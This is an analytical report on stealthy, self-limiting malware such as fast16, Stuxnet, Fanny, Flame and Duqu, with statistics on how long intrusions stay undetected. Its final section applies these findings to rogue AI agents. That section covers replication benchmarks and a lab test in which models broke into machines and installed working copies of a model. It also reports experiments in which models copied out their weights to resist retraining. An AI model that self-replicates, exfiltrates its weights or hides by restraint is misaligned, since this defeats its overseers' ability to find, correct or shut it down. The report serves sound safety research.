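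The carrier had room for several spreading modules, but the recovered copy contains only one. That module looked for other Windows 2000 and XP machines on the network, copied the carrier to them through shared folders and started it there. SentinelOne thinks it relied on weak or default administrator passwords. Symantec's *Fast16*, published a month later, describes it as using the logged-on user's permissions. In both accounts it spread through ordinary Windows functions, so it didn't need zero-days like those that made Stuxnet's files look important. After each wave, the carrier waited a set time and tried again, until it had failed too often or met an external stopping condition.

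The configuration specified which address ranges the worm could try. According to Symantec, the worm also checked every candidate address against the blocks that organisations use internally and against its own part of the network. Symantec concludes that the worm's makers built it to stay inside the target's network. The check would have kept it off the open internet, but nearly every organisation uses the same internal blocks, so if someone carried an infected laptop from one office to another, the worm might have found permitted addresses there too.

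Before installing itself, the worm also searched the Windows registry for 18 security products and stopped if it found any of them, unless an operator had forced the installation. Many of the 18 were personal firewalls, which warn a user about unexpected connections. The makers thus accepted fewer infections to reduce the risk of detection.

The driver was even more selective. It examined only programs built with Intel's compiler and altered only those containing particular sequences of machine code, which it identified using 101 rules. When SentinelOne ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more. Symantec confirmed that two of the targets were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. In these programs, the main tampering began only when a simulation involved high explosives and the simulated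 material had reached a density that uranium reaches only in an implosion. The driver then lowered some of the results, such as the pressure. Kim Zetter explains in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would have wrongly concluded that their weapon design was failing.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an earlier independent analysis, described the pattern of the tampering but did not identify the physical process. The code left values unchanged up to a threshold, then lowered them linearly. Reversemode guessed that the target was a simulation of how materials behave under stress.

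The tampering may not have been subtle. In one of the three routines Symantec describes, the output fell by about 1 percent for every percent the density rose above the trigger. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1 to 5 percent unusual. A simulation that went well past the trigger would have shown a larger drop. Symantec also found signs that the makers had added rules for an older version of the software after those for a newer one. The engineers may have noticed strange results, blamed the new version instead of the worm, and gone back to the old one.

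They could also have checked a doubtful result by repeating the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne argues that the worm made this check less likely to expose it by infecting the facility's other machines, so that they would all give the same wrong answer. Infecting another host in the same facility may therefore have lowered fast16's risk of discovery, although in the exposure model every additional host raises that risk.

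### How long fast16 was active, and who made it

Someone uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, a public malware scanning service, on 8 October 2016, according to The Hacker News (2026). Zetter gives October 2017, but SentinelOne's "nearly a decade ago" fits the earlier date better. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a file that mentioned fast16. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the uploaded sample in 2019 and tried for years to decipher it. He and Vitaly Kamluk eventually succeeded with the help of AI.

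fast16 went unrecognised for more than twenty years, from its build date to the explanation in April 2026. Nobody knows how much of that time it was running. Symantec found rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software, which suggests an operation lasting years. The driver does not work on Windows 7 (released in October 2009) or anything later, so the sabotage would have ended as the target replaced its computers. Selective spreading therefore probably does little to explain why the worm stayed unnoticed in the second half of the period, when few machines could still run the driver. For the last nine and a half years, a copy was available to anyone who searched the right collection. When SentinelOne published, only one of VirusTotal's scanning engines classed it as malicious, and with limited confidence.

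SentinelOne also writes that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, which is true only if Stuxnet is dated from 2010, when it became public. Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rightly objects to this claim, though the Chinese firm's report is openly political. Stuxnet 0.5 was in circulation by November 2007, and its makers had registered its command servers in November 2005, less than three months after the build date of the fast16 carrier. Zetter calls the two programs contemporaries.

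The best clue to who made fast16 is the file that the Shadow Brokers leaked, part of a collection of tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It listed drivers that the agency's operators might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid interfering with friendly operations. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The agency therefore knew of the program and did not consider it hostile, which would make sense if the United States or an ally had written it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and "probably US in origin". Zetter thinks the United States, Israel or another ally likely created it, but the evidence is circumstantial.

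The victim's identity is also inferred. Schneier writes that fast16 was deployed against Iran, but nobody has published evidence from an infected Iranian computer. Albright bases his case for Iran on the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the makers would have needed, but says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. An analysis from the group that worked with Symantec, carried in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran only a "credible target".

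### Fanny and the limit on generations

Fanny spread by USB stick and collected information about computers that had no internet connection. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* attributes it to the Equation group, a spying operation with suspected ties to the NSA. If its timestamp is genuine, Fanny was built on 28 July 2008. Kaspersky received a copy that December, so the worm can't have been built more than about five months after that date.

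Each copy of Fanny contained a counter that went down by one with every successful infection along a chain. When the counter reached one, the worm cleaned the USB stick and stopped spreading. The counter therefore limits the number of generations, not the number of infections per stick as Stuxnet's cap did. If each host infects R others on average and the counter allows n further generations, the expected total from one seed is

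1 + R + R² + ... + Rⁿ

This total is finite even when R is above 1. With an R of 2, five generations give 63 hosts, ten give 2,047 and fifteen give 65,535. The worm's author can therefore guarantee an end to each chain without knowing R, but needs a fairly good estimate of it to predict the size of the outbreak. Kaspersky does not report the counter's starting value.

The outbreak was large in any case. After taking over the address of Fanny's command server, Kaspersky saw 11,200 different IP addresses contact it over five months, more than half of them in Pakistan. This was years after the worm's release, and Kaspersky guessed that there might have been as many as 50,000 infections in 2009. The number of IP addresses can differ from the number of infected computers, as the Code Red counts showed, and the count left out machines without an internet connection.

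Fanny's operators chose their targets from computers the worm had already infected. It stored each computer's details in a hidden area of the USB stick that carried it, and sent them to the operators when the stick was plugged into an infected machine that was online. The operators could send commands back the same way. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* reports that the operators seem to have moved some victims on to more capable spying tools. A worm used for reconnaissance needs to spread more widely than one built to do damage, because its operators use it to find machines of interest.

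Fanny stayed unnoticed for so long largely because it was mistaken for ordinary criminal malware. In 2010, researchers studying Stuxnet learned that another program, Fanny, had used the same flaw in Windows shortcut files earlier. Security software had labelled it Zlob, the name of a large malware family, and very few people looked further. Kaspersky found code in Fanny that imitates a common bot, apparently so that automatic scanners would classify it as one and delete it without proper analysis.

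Kaspersky's researchers linked Fanny to the Equation group in 2014, when a detection they had written for the group's other tools also matched it. They published the link in 2015. Fanny was known to be malicious after about two years, but more than six years passed before anyone publicly identified it as a state's spying tool. Its makers had not hidden it especially well, and the component meant to conceal the worm's files also made some standard Windows folders disappear from view.

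### Spreading on command

Flame was a large spying program that could record audio, take screenshots and copy files. It could spread over local networks and by USB stick, but according to Kaspersky's 2012 analysis it did so only when its operators told it to. Unlike Stuxnet's makers, they could look at a new victim before deciding whether to go further. This control required a connection to a command server, which a defender might notice and an isolated machine could not make.

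Several groups came across Flame at about the same time. Virus Bulletin's *Flame worm one of the most complex threats ever discovered* (2012) credits Iran's computer emergency team with the first report. Kaspersky found Flame while looking for another program, which had been wiping computers in Iran. CrySyS Lab, at a university in Budapest, began the analysis behind its *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) in May 2012. InternetNews' *Flamer* (2012) reports that CrySyS alerted Symantec, which discovered that it already had the file. Mikko Hyppönen of the security firm F-Secure called the episode a failure of the antivirus industry.

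Kaspersky later put the number of machines infected by Flame at roughly 5,000 to 6,000. Any such figure is uncertain, because the worm could remove itself. G DATA's *Flame / Flamer /Skywiper* (2012) concludes that nobody will ever know how many computers it infected.

Kaspersky found Gauss a few weeks after Flame by looking for programs that resembled it, and announced it in August 2012. The oldest known parts of Gauss dated from the late summer of 2011, about a year before the announcement. Gauss stole browser passwords and details of bank accounts, mostly in Lebanon. Kaspersky counted about 2,500 infected machines among its own customers and thought the total might be in the tens of thousands, but never established how Gauss reached them. Gauss did put a data-collecting module on USB sticks, and could also remove it.

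Gauss also carried an encrypted payload that it can decrypt only on a computer with particular folder names. The program combines the names of certain folders on the machine, including those of installed software, and puts each combination through a one-way calculation ten thousand times. It then compares the result with a value stored in the code. If they match, a second calculation on the same names produces the decryption key. An analyst cannot work backward from the stored value to the names, so even with the whole program they have to guess what was installed on the target.

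Kaspersky tried millions of combinations and then, in August 2012, published the data and asked cryptographers for help. No one has publicly reported decrypting the payload. The ten thousand repetitions slow each guess, but a fast modern computer can still make a great many. The main obstacle is probably that the right names include an unusual piece of software that outsiders may never have heard of.

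Anyone who read Stuxnet's target check could work out what it was meant to attack. Gauss avoided this by encrypting its payload so that only a machine with the right folder names could unlock it. This also made mistakes harder to correct, because one renamed folder on the target would keep the payload locked. The encryption hid the payload's purpose but not Gauss itself, which researchers found within about a year, and the locked section gave them another reason to study it.

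Duqu, a spying program closely related to Stuxnet, did not spread on its own. Its operators sent commands to install it on other machines in the same network, and it removed itself after 30 or 36 days, depending on the configuration, unless they extended that period. Kaspersky estimated that it had infected only about fifty machines. CrySyS found it in 2011 while investigating an incident at a European company, and Symantec described it publicly that October. Judging by build dates, the attacks had begun in late 2010, so Duqu went unnoticed for less than a year despite its limited spread.

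### When a narrow purpose did not keep the spread narrow

A spying group may be interested in only a few hundred victims and still release a worm that infects anyone. LitterDrifter, which the security firm Check Point described in November 2023, came from Gamaredon, a group that Ukraine's security service links to Russian intelligence. Gamaredon works almost entirely against Ukraine, but the worm copied itself to USB sticks without checking whose they were, and Check Point saw signs of infections in the United States, Germany, Poland, Vietnam and Chile. Check Point did not publish a count of infected machines.

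Such a count exists for a variant of PlugX, a spying tool used by several groups that researchers connect with China. Around 2020, one of these groups added the ability to spread by USB stick. The operators later abandoned the variant's command server. In September 2023, the French security firm Sekoia took over the server's IP address for seven dollars and recorded which machines were still trying to reach it. Sekoia recorded connections from between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses every day, and from almost 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries over six months.

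The daily figure is the better guide to the number of infected computers, because most computers' IP addresses change over six months. Even this smaller figure is about as large as Symantec's count for Stuxnet, although the owners of this worm had stopped using it. The worm had no kill date to end the outbreak, so it kept spreading on USB sticks, and any new owner of the address it contacted could have sent it commands.

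### The cases compared

The table lists the programs by their earliest known date, which is either a build date or the date of the first sample or infection.

| Program | Earliest date | Spread rule | Hosts | Recognised | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | August 2005 (build) | Permitted address ranges, pauses between waves, avoided listed security products | Unknown | April 2026 | Search for early malware written in Lua, and a leaked NSA file |
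| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 (sample) | Engineers' project files only, until July 2009 | Unknown, probably few | February 2013 | Research on later versions |
| Flame | About 2008 (samples) | Only on operators' command | Perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 | May 2012 | Investigations of attacks in Iran |
| Fanny | July 2008 (build) | USB sticks, limited number of generations | 11,200 addresses years later; perhaps 50,000 in 2009 | 2010 as common malware, 2015 as a spying tool | Detection written for related tools |
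| Stuxnet 1.x | June 2009 (infection) | Several routes, three computers per USB stick | At least 100,000 | June 2010 | Crashing computers |
| Duqu | Late 2010 (build) | Moved by operators, removed itself after about a month | About 50 | October 2011 | Investigation at one victim |
| Gauss | Late summer 2011 (build) | Main method unknown | 2,500 counted, perhaps tens of thousands | August 2012 | Resemblance to Flame |
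| PlugX, USB variant | About 2020 | No effective limit | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | By early 2023 | Investigations of infected computers |
| LitterDrifter | Not established | No limit reported | No count | November 2023 | Monitoring of a known group |

Zetter writes that Stuxnet went undetected for three years, counting from 2007, when version 0.5 was in use, to the 2010 discovery of a later version. Because the count starts with one version and ends with another, the versions need separate rows.

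### Whether fewer hosts meant longer concealment

The five programs with a usable host estimate and time to recognition show no sign that smaller outbreaks stayed hidden for longer. Duqu had about 50 hosts and went unrecognized for less than a year. Stuxnet 1.x had at least 2,000 times as many and went unrecognized for just under a year. Gauss had a host count between theirs and also took about a year to be recognized, while Flame took about four. Fanny had more hosts than Duqu and probably more than Flame, yet it was not correctly identified for over six years.

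The differences are even larger when measured in exposure. If each of Duqu's 50 hosts stayed infected for 36 days, its exposure was 1,800 host-days. If Fanny had only 5,000 hosts on average, it accumulated about 11 million host-days in six years. On these rough figures, a day on one of Duqu's hosts was thousands of times more likely to lead to recognition than a day on one of Fanny's. This may be partly because of who the victims were, since one company that calls in a capable laboratory helps defenders more than thousands of home computers whose owners never investigate.

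Time to recognition tracks the release date much more closely than the number of hosts. The four programs from before 2009 all took about four years or more to be correctly identified, while the three from 2009 to 2011 all took about one. An obvious reason is the discovery of Stuxnet in June 2010, after which analysts knew such programs existed and had code to compare. Fanny had been out for nearly two years by then, whereas Duqu appeared afterward.

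The timing of discovery also explains much of this pattern. Analysts recognised five of the seven programs between June 2010 and February 2013. When one wave of research exposes programs of different ages, the oldest will have been hidden longest, whatever limits their makers chose. Flame's four years and Gauss's one reflect when each program was built more than how well it hid.

Restraint may still delay a program's discovery. The makers may have restrained the program because they expected careful defenders, in which case it would have been found even sooner without the limits. Duqu's targets were probably better guarded than the average owner of a USB stick infected with Fanny. A fair test would compare a restrained and an unrestrained worm on the same victims in the same years.

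### What is missing from the record

The worms that would matter most to this question are those nobody has found. Suppose someone released 100 worms in 2005, and each had a 5 percent chance of being recognised each year. After 21 years, analysts would have recognised about 66 of them, in nine years on average. Once all 100 had been recognised, the average would be 20 years. Averaging only the 66 known cases would therefore underestimate the time by more than half.

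The gap is larger for recent worms. A worm released in 2023 can be in the table only if it was recognized within three years, while one from 2005 could have taken twenty. Newer worms would therefore appear to be caught faster even if defenders had not improved.

The record is also biased the other way, toward worms that took a long time to recognize. A worm that stayed on ten machines and did nothing of interest may never reach a malware collection, and if it does, analysts have little reason to spend months on it. Researchers are more likely to publish on a program that went unexplained for twenty years than on one deleted after a week. The record probably lacks many quiet worms that failed early, as well as those that are still hidden.

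The discoveries were also not independent, so the table's nine rows provide fewer than nine separate tests of how long a quiet program can go unnoticed. Research on Stuxnet drew attention to the sample that turned out to be Fanny, and analysts recognised Duqu by its resemblance to Stuxnet. Research on Flame led to the discovery of Gauss. SentinelOne found fast16 because it was looking for the origin of a design that Flame made famous, in which the malware runs its own small interpreter for Lua, a scripting language. If Stuxnet had not crashed computers in Iran, several of the other dates in the table might be much later or missing.

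Links between pieces of malware can also reveal that others remain undiscovered. *Stuxnet Weapon Has At Least 4 Cousins* (Finkle, 2011) reported Kaspersky's conclusion that Stuxnet was likely one of at least five weapons built on a single platform since 2007. Duqu was the only relative publicly known at the time.

Forged build dates also weaken the record. Kaspersky found files in Flame with obviously false dates of 1992, 1994 and 1995. Symantec reports that fast16 copied the dates of genuine Windows files when it installed itself, so its makers were willing to falsify dates on a victim's disk. The build date inside the program is a separate record, and other evidence supports it. One of the security products on fast16's list came from Sygate, which Symantec bought in August 2005 and whose products it discontinued by November. A forger could have planted this too, but would have had little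 reason to make a program look older and so harder to use.

Defenders held copies of several of these programs long before anyone understood them. Kaspersky had Fanny for about six years, and fast16 was on VirusTotal for more than nine. SentinelOne suspects that other important programs are still in collections, filed as old but interesting samples that nobody has had the context to explain.

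## Detection times measured across many intrusions

The famous cases are too few to give a typical detection time, and several were discovered only because of the others. Larger records cover hundreds of intrusions or millions of machines. Few of the intruders were worms, but the records show how long hidden access usually lasts.

### Zero-days in use, 2008 to 2011

Zero-day attacks are hard to study because researchers don't know what to look for until the flaw becomes public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) therefore searched old records. Since February 2008, Symantec had logged the programs downloaded by 11 million of its customers' Windows computers. The logs covered about 300 million different files, both harmless and malicious.

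Bilge and Dumitras took a list of publicly known flaws and looked up which malware exploited each one. They collected the digital fingerprints of every file that Symantec's antivirus software had identified as that malware, then searched the download log for them. If a file appeared in the log before the flaw it exploited became public, someone had apparently used the flaw as a zero-day.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. The dates in their own table give a longer average of about 360 days, a difference they do not explain.

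The paper's table shows that 15 of the 18 attacks each reached no more than 102 of the 11 million computers, and that four of those appeared on only one machine each. These four did not stay secret the longest. They lasted 19, 56, 149 and 495 days, while the three widest attacks, on 20,000 to 1.5 million machines, lasted 319, 261 and 885 days. The comparison can understate how long the narrow attacks lasted, because durations were counted from the first download in the log, and a rare file may have been in use elsewhere for months by then.

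The results for the two widest attacks, both involving worms, are also doubtful. The method counts any file that the antivirus software assigns to a worm's family, even an early version that did not yet use the flaw. In both cases the first file dates from the first half of February 2008, just as the log began. One of the flaws is the Windows shortcut flaw that Fanny and Stuxnet used, and Fanny's build date is five months later than that first file. Either someone else already had the flaw or the method counted a file that did not exploit it. Axelrod and Iliev's figure of 370,000 undetected Conficker infections also appears in this paper, so it may have the same problem.

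The durations for most of the other attacks are probably too short. An attack that ended in December 2008 could appear to have lasted ten months at most, because the log went back no further. According to the dates in the table, attackers had used the flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 for an average of 213 days, and those disclosed in 2010 and 2011 for an average of 544 days. Bilge and Dumitras call their durations lower bounds.

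The method also missed zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. The paper puts the number at 24, but the yearly totals it cites imply 36. Most of the missed malware changed its file with every copy. Other attacks used documents instead of programs, ran through websites, or hit too few organisations to show up in the sample. The method would probably have missed a quiet worm on ten machines for that last reason.

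The 312 days measure how long attackers used a flaw before it was disclosed, not how long any one machine stayed infected. After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and antivirus firms began to look for them. A worm that depended on such a flaw would then be carrying code that many scanners recognised, even if it had spread cautiously for a year.

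Limiting how many copies a worm makes can make its file more suspicious. Bilge and Dumitras point to reputation systems, which score a program partly by how many computers have it and give rare programs worse scores.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Ablon and Bogart (2017) wrote *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* for RAND, an American policy research organisation, using records from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and 79 of them relied on flaws that were still publicly unknown.

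Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to include flaws that were still secret as well as those that had become public. As with the worms, averaging only the public cases would have underestimated how long flaws stay secret. Suppose ten exploits are under observation when the flaw behind one of them becomes public. The estimated chance of a flaw staying secret that long is 9/10. The data on two more exploits then end with their flaws still secret, and later the flaw behind one of the remaining seven becomes public. The estimate falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 percent. The method counts the two whose data ended early for as long as they were observed, without guessing when their flaws would have become public.

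The 127 exploits with suitable records lasted 6.9 years on average, with a median of 5.07 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted a long life, so an attacker had no obvious way to pick a durable flaw, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a link.

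Ablon and Bogart also estimated that in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of a stockpile. This is hard to reconcile with the average life, because a constant risk of 5.7 percent a year would give an average of about 17 years. The survival analysis left out 80 of the exploits, and the 5.7 percent is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, which may explain some of the gap.

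A flaw with a 5.7 percent yearly risk of exposure has an 84 percent chance of staying secret for three years, while one with an average life of 6.9 years has a 65 percent chance. For a worm that needs four independent flaws, the chance that all of them stay secret that long is 49 percent using the first figure and 18 percent using the second. Both are well below the 81 percent that followed from the rediscovery rate Axelrod and Iliev reported, so Stuxnet's makers may have had more reason to hurry than that rate implied.

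These lifetimes begin when a developer finds the flaw, whether or not anyone uses it. One group of developers estimated that half of its exploits were never used. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the RAND figures are therefore closer to persistence, the chance that an unused resource survives, than to stealth. The developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits became unusable because the software's code changed, and that none did because a customer had used it. But they seldom knew what customers did with an exploit, so this is weak evidence that careful use is safe.

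Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the study's sample is small and possibly unusual. It also objects that the study measures public disclosure, while critics of stockpiling worry about rival governments finding the same flaws in secret. That objection matters less here, because a government could secretly find a flaw without exposing a worm that uses it.

Both studies describe a period that is over. Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw an average of seven days before the patch, but does not estimate how long a flaw in quiet use stays secret today. How long such flaws stay secret has no bearing on worms like fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5, which spread without any zero-day.

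### Dwell times in 2025

Kutscher works for Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins and publishes yearly statistics about them. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The report also gives the share of cases in which each party first revealed the intrusion:

| Who revealed the intrusion | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
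|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The security site ZeroHunt, quoting Help Net Security's account of the report, gives a median detection time of about 9 days for intrusions that organisations found themselves. The median was 25 days for intrusions they learned about from outsiders, up from 11 days in 2024.

Ransomware shortens the overall median dwell time because its operators reveal themselves when they lock the victim's files and demand money. Their dwell time therefore measures how long they took to prepare rather than how long they could have stayed hidden. For example, if six ransomware attacks each last 5 days and five spying operations each last 122 days, the median is 5 days. Replacing one of the ransomware attacks with another spying operation would raise the median to 122 days without any change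 in how well defenders detect intrusions.

A quiet worm has more in common with espionage intrusions, which Mandiant found went undetected for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program, lasted 393 days on average. Attackers install it on network equipment and other devices that cannot run ordinary security software.

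Mandiant's figures include only detected intrusions that the firm investigated, so the most successful ones are missing. Some of the recorded times may also be too short. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so when they find a year-old intrusion, they may have no record of how it began.

Dwell times can give a rough estimate of how long a worm will go unnoticed if each infected organisation has the same chance of detecting it every day. A median dwell time of 122 days means a daily chance of about 0.57 percent. If ten organisations are infected from the first day, there is an even chance that at least one will notice within about 12 days. With fifty, the time falls to about two and a half days.

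Real worms have lasted far longer. Stuxnet 1.x went unrecognised for 359 days, partly because one organisation can detect a worm without exposing it everywhere, as Symantec's generic "Trojan Horse" alerts showed. If only one local detection in a hundred led to public recognition, a worm in ten organisations would go unrecognised for about 3.3 years, assuming it reinfected every organisation that removed it. The daily risk h in the exposure model combines the chance of local detection with the chance that detection leads to public recognition. Mandiant's data can help estimate the first, at least for intruders who get caught, but none of these datasets measures the second.

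### Long intrusions without self-replication

In 2020, intruders reached thousands of organisations without a worm. They had broken into SolarWinds, an American company, and inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, its network-management software. Customers then installed the updates themselves. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* dates the intruders' first test to October 2019 and says they had been in the company's systems for at least nine months by then. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* cites a New York regulator's finding that they inserted the malicious code on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds released the altered updates between March and June.

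Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded a tampered update. The company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. It had an interest in a low number, but CISA (2021), the American cybersecurity agency, also said in a joint statement with other agencies that far fewer than 18,000 had suffered further intrusion. The agencies had by then identified fewer than ten government agencies among those victims.

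The security firm FireEye alerted SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, after investigating a break-in on its own network. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that the spying had gone unnoticed for almost nine months. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds itself for close to two years before they were detected.

Most copies did nothing after installation, and some sat on servers without internet access. If 10,000 servers ran the altered software for an average of 200 days, the total would be 2 million host-days, and at the assumed h of 0.00001 the chance of nobody noticing would have been about one in 500 million. An idle copy inside a trusted update must therefore have been much less conspicuous than the model's h implies. The many copies did not expose the operation quickly, and an organisation that the intruders had chosen to pursue eventually discovered it.

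Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese government, stayed hidden even longer. The agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It relied largely on stolen accounts and on administrative tools already on the machines. The five-year figure describes the longest cases rather than a typical dwell time, and undiscovered intrusions could have lasted longer.

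Self-replication would have done little to hide the SolarWinds or Volt Typhoon operations. SolarWinds' own update system already distributed the malicious code, and customers had good reason to trust that system. Volt Typhoon's operators could log in as employees, whereas a worm would have left an unfamiliar program on each machine. A worm also copies itself without an operator judging whether each machine is worth the risk.

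Self-replication can help an intruder stay hidden where human control would be more visible, or impossible. Operators cannot log in to a computer that has no outside connection, so Stuxnet and Fanny had to travel on USB sticks. A worm that runs without outside instructions also needs no regular contact with a command server. In the SolarWinds intrusion, such contact later helped the company estimate how many customers the intruders had hacked. If SentinelOne is right about fast16, copying itself to neighbouring machines made its false results harder to catch. Spare copies may also let an intruder survive a clean-up, but that helps only after somebody has noticed something.

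These cases can't show how much of the difference is due to copying. The long intrusions had skilled operators, and many took place on equipment that few defenders monitored. A worm confined to the same equipment might last just as long on each device. But it would face new defenders each time it reached another organisation, unlike operators who stay in one network.

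## What quiet worms imply for a cautious AI agent

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers outside its developers' control and against their wishes. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published what it called the rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes METR's model as covering autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The record of quiet worms suggests that such an agent might also go unnoticed for a long time. The argument has five premises:

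1. Some worms that chose their hosts carefully went unrecognised for years.
2. They lasted that long because of their restraint.
3. An AI agent could choose its hosts with more judgement than fixed code can.
4. The agent could copy itself to those hosts and keep running there.
5. The agent would be patient enough to do this slowly.

If all five are true, a rogue agent could persist for years and grow without anyone knowing.

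fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5 did go unrecognised for years. It is much less clear that restraint was the reason, because known worms with fewer hosts did not stay hidden for longer, and both programs spent years as unexplained files in a malware collection. The remaining premises depend on what AI agents can do and are inclined to do.

Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies than they once did. Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version reduced this ability to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model is released. Over the same period, models' measured ability to replicate themselves rose steeply.

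### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides self-replication into separate skills: obtaining computing power, money and a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of its attempts would meet that standard, and on somebody else's network the failed attempts might give the agent away.

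Later models did better. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the RepliBench tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines.

AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row while staying undetected. An agent with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, even if nobody was looking for it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try.

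In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research reported a test that combined these steps. They set up pairs of simulated machines on an isolated network. One ran an AI agent, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. They prompted the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model and its harness, the program that lets a model run commands. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

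| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
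| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, a model anyone can download. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 falls to 73 percent, GPT-5.4 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B to 7 percent.

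Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29. Most of the improvement was therefore in moving and starting the model.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. In the second round, agents running on a machine that an earlier agent had set up succeeded in 9 percent of runs. In the third, 6 percent of runs without a refusal succeeded. A copy that succeeds 9 percent of the time must attack about eleven machines to leave one successor on average, the minimum for an outbreak to sustain itself. The second-round agents took full control of 107 machines and produced 10 working copies, so an outbreak like this would leave about ten broken-into machines for every new host, and each of their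 owners might investigate. At Opus 4.6's success rate, two targets per copy would be more than enough for an outbreak to grow.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It received one prompt at the start, and making all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it.

These targets were much easier to attack than a company's network. Each had a single, simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and the application contained login details that real web applications rarely expose. The prompt named the target, and every target had enough graphics processors (GPUs) to run the model. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both exploitable and powerful enough to run the model, but they did not test this. That is a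 serious omission for a cautious agent, because searching for victims made Code Red easy to notice.

### Whether an agent would try, and wait

The agents in the Palisade test copied themselves because the prompt told them to. AISI reports no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, although its published results cover only models released up to October 2025.

In some experiments, models have tried to copy themselves without a direct order. According to the Palisade paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in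 the control condition. These experiments show that a model may copy itself when it has a strong reason to, but not that it would then stay mostly inactive for months.

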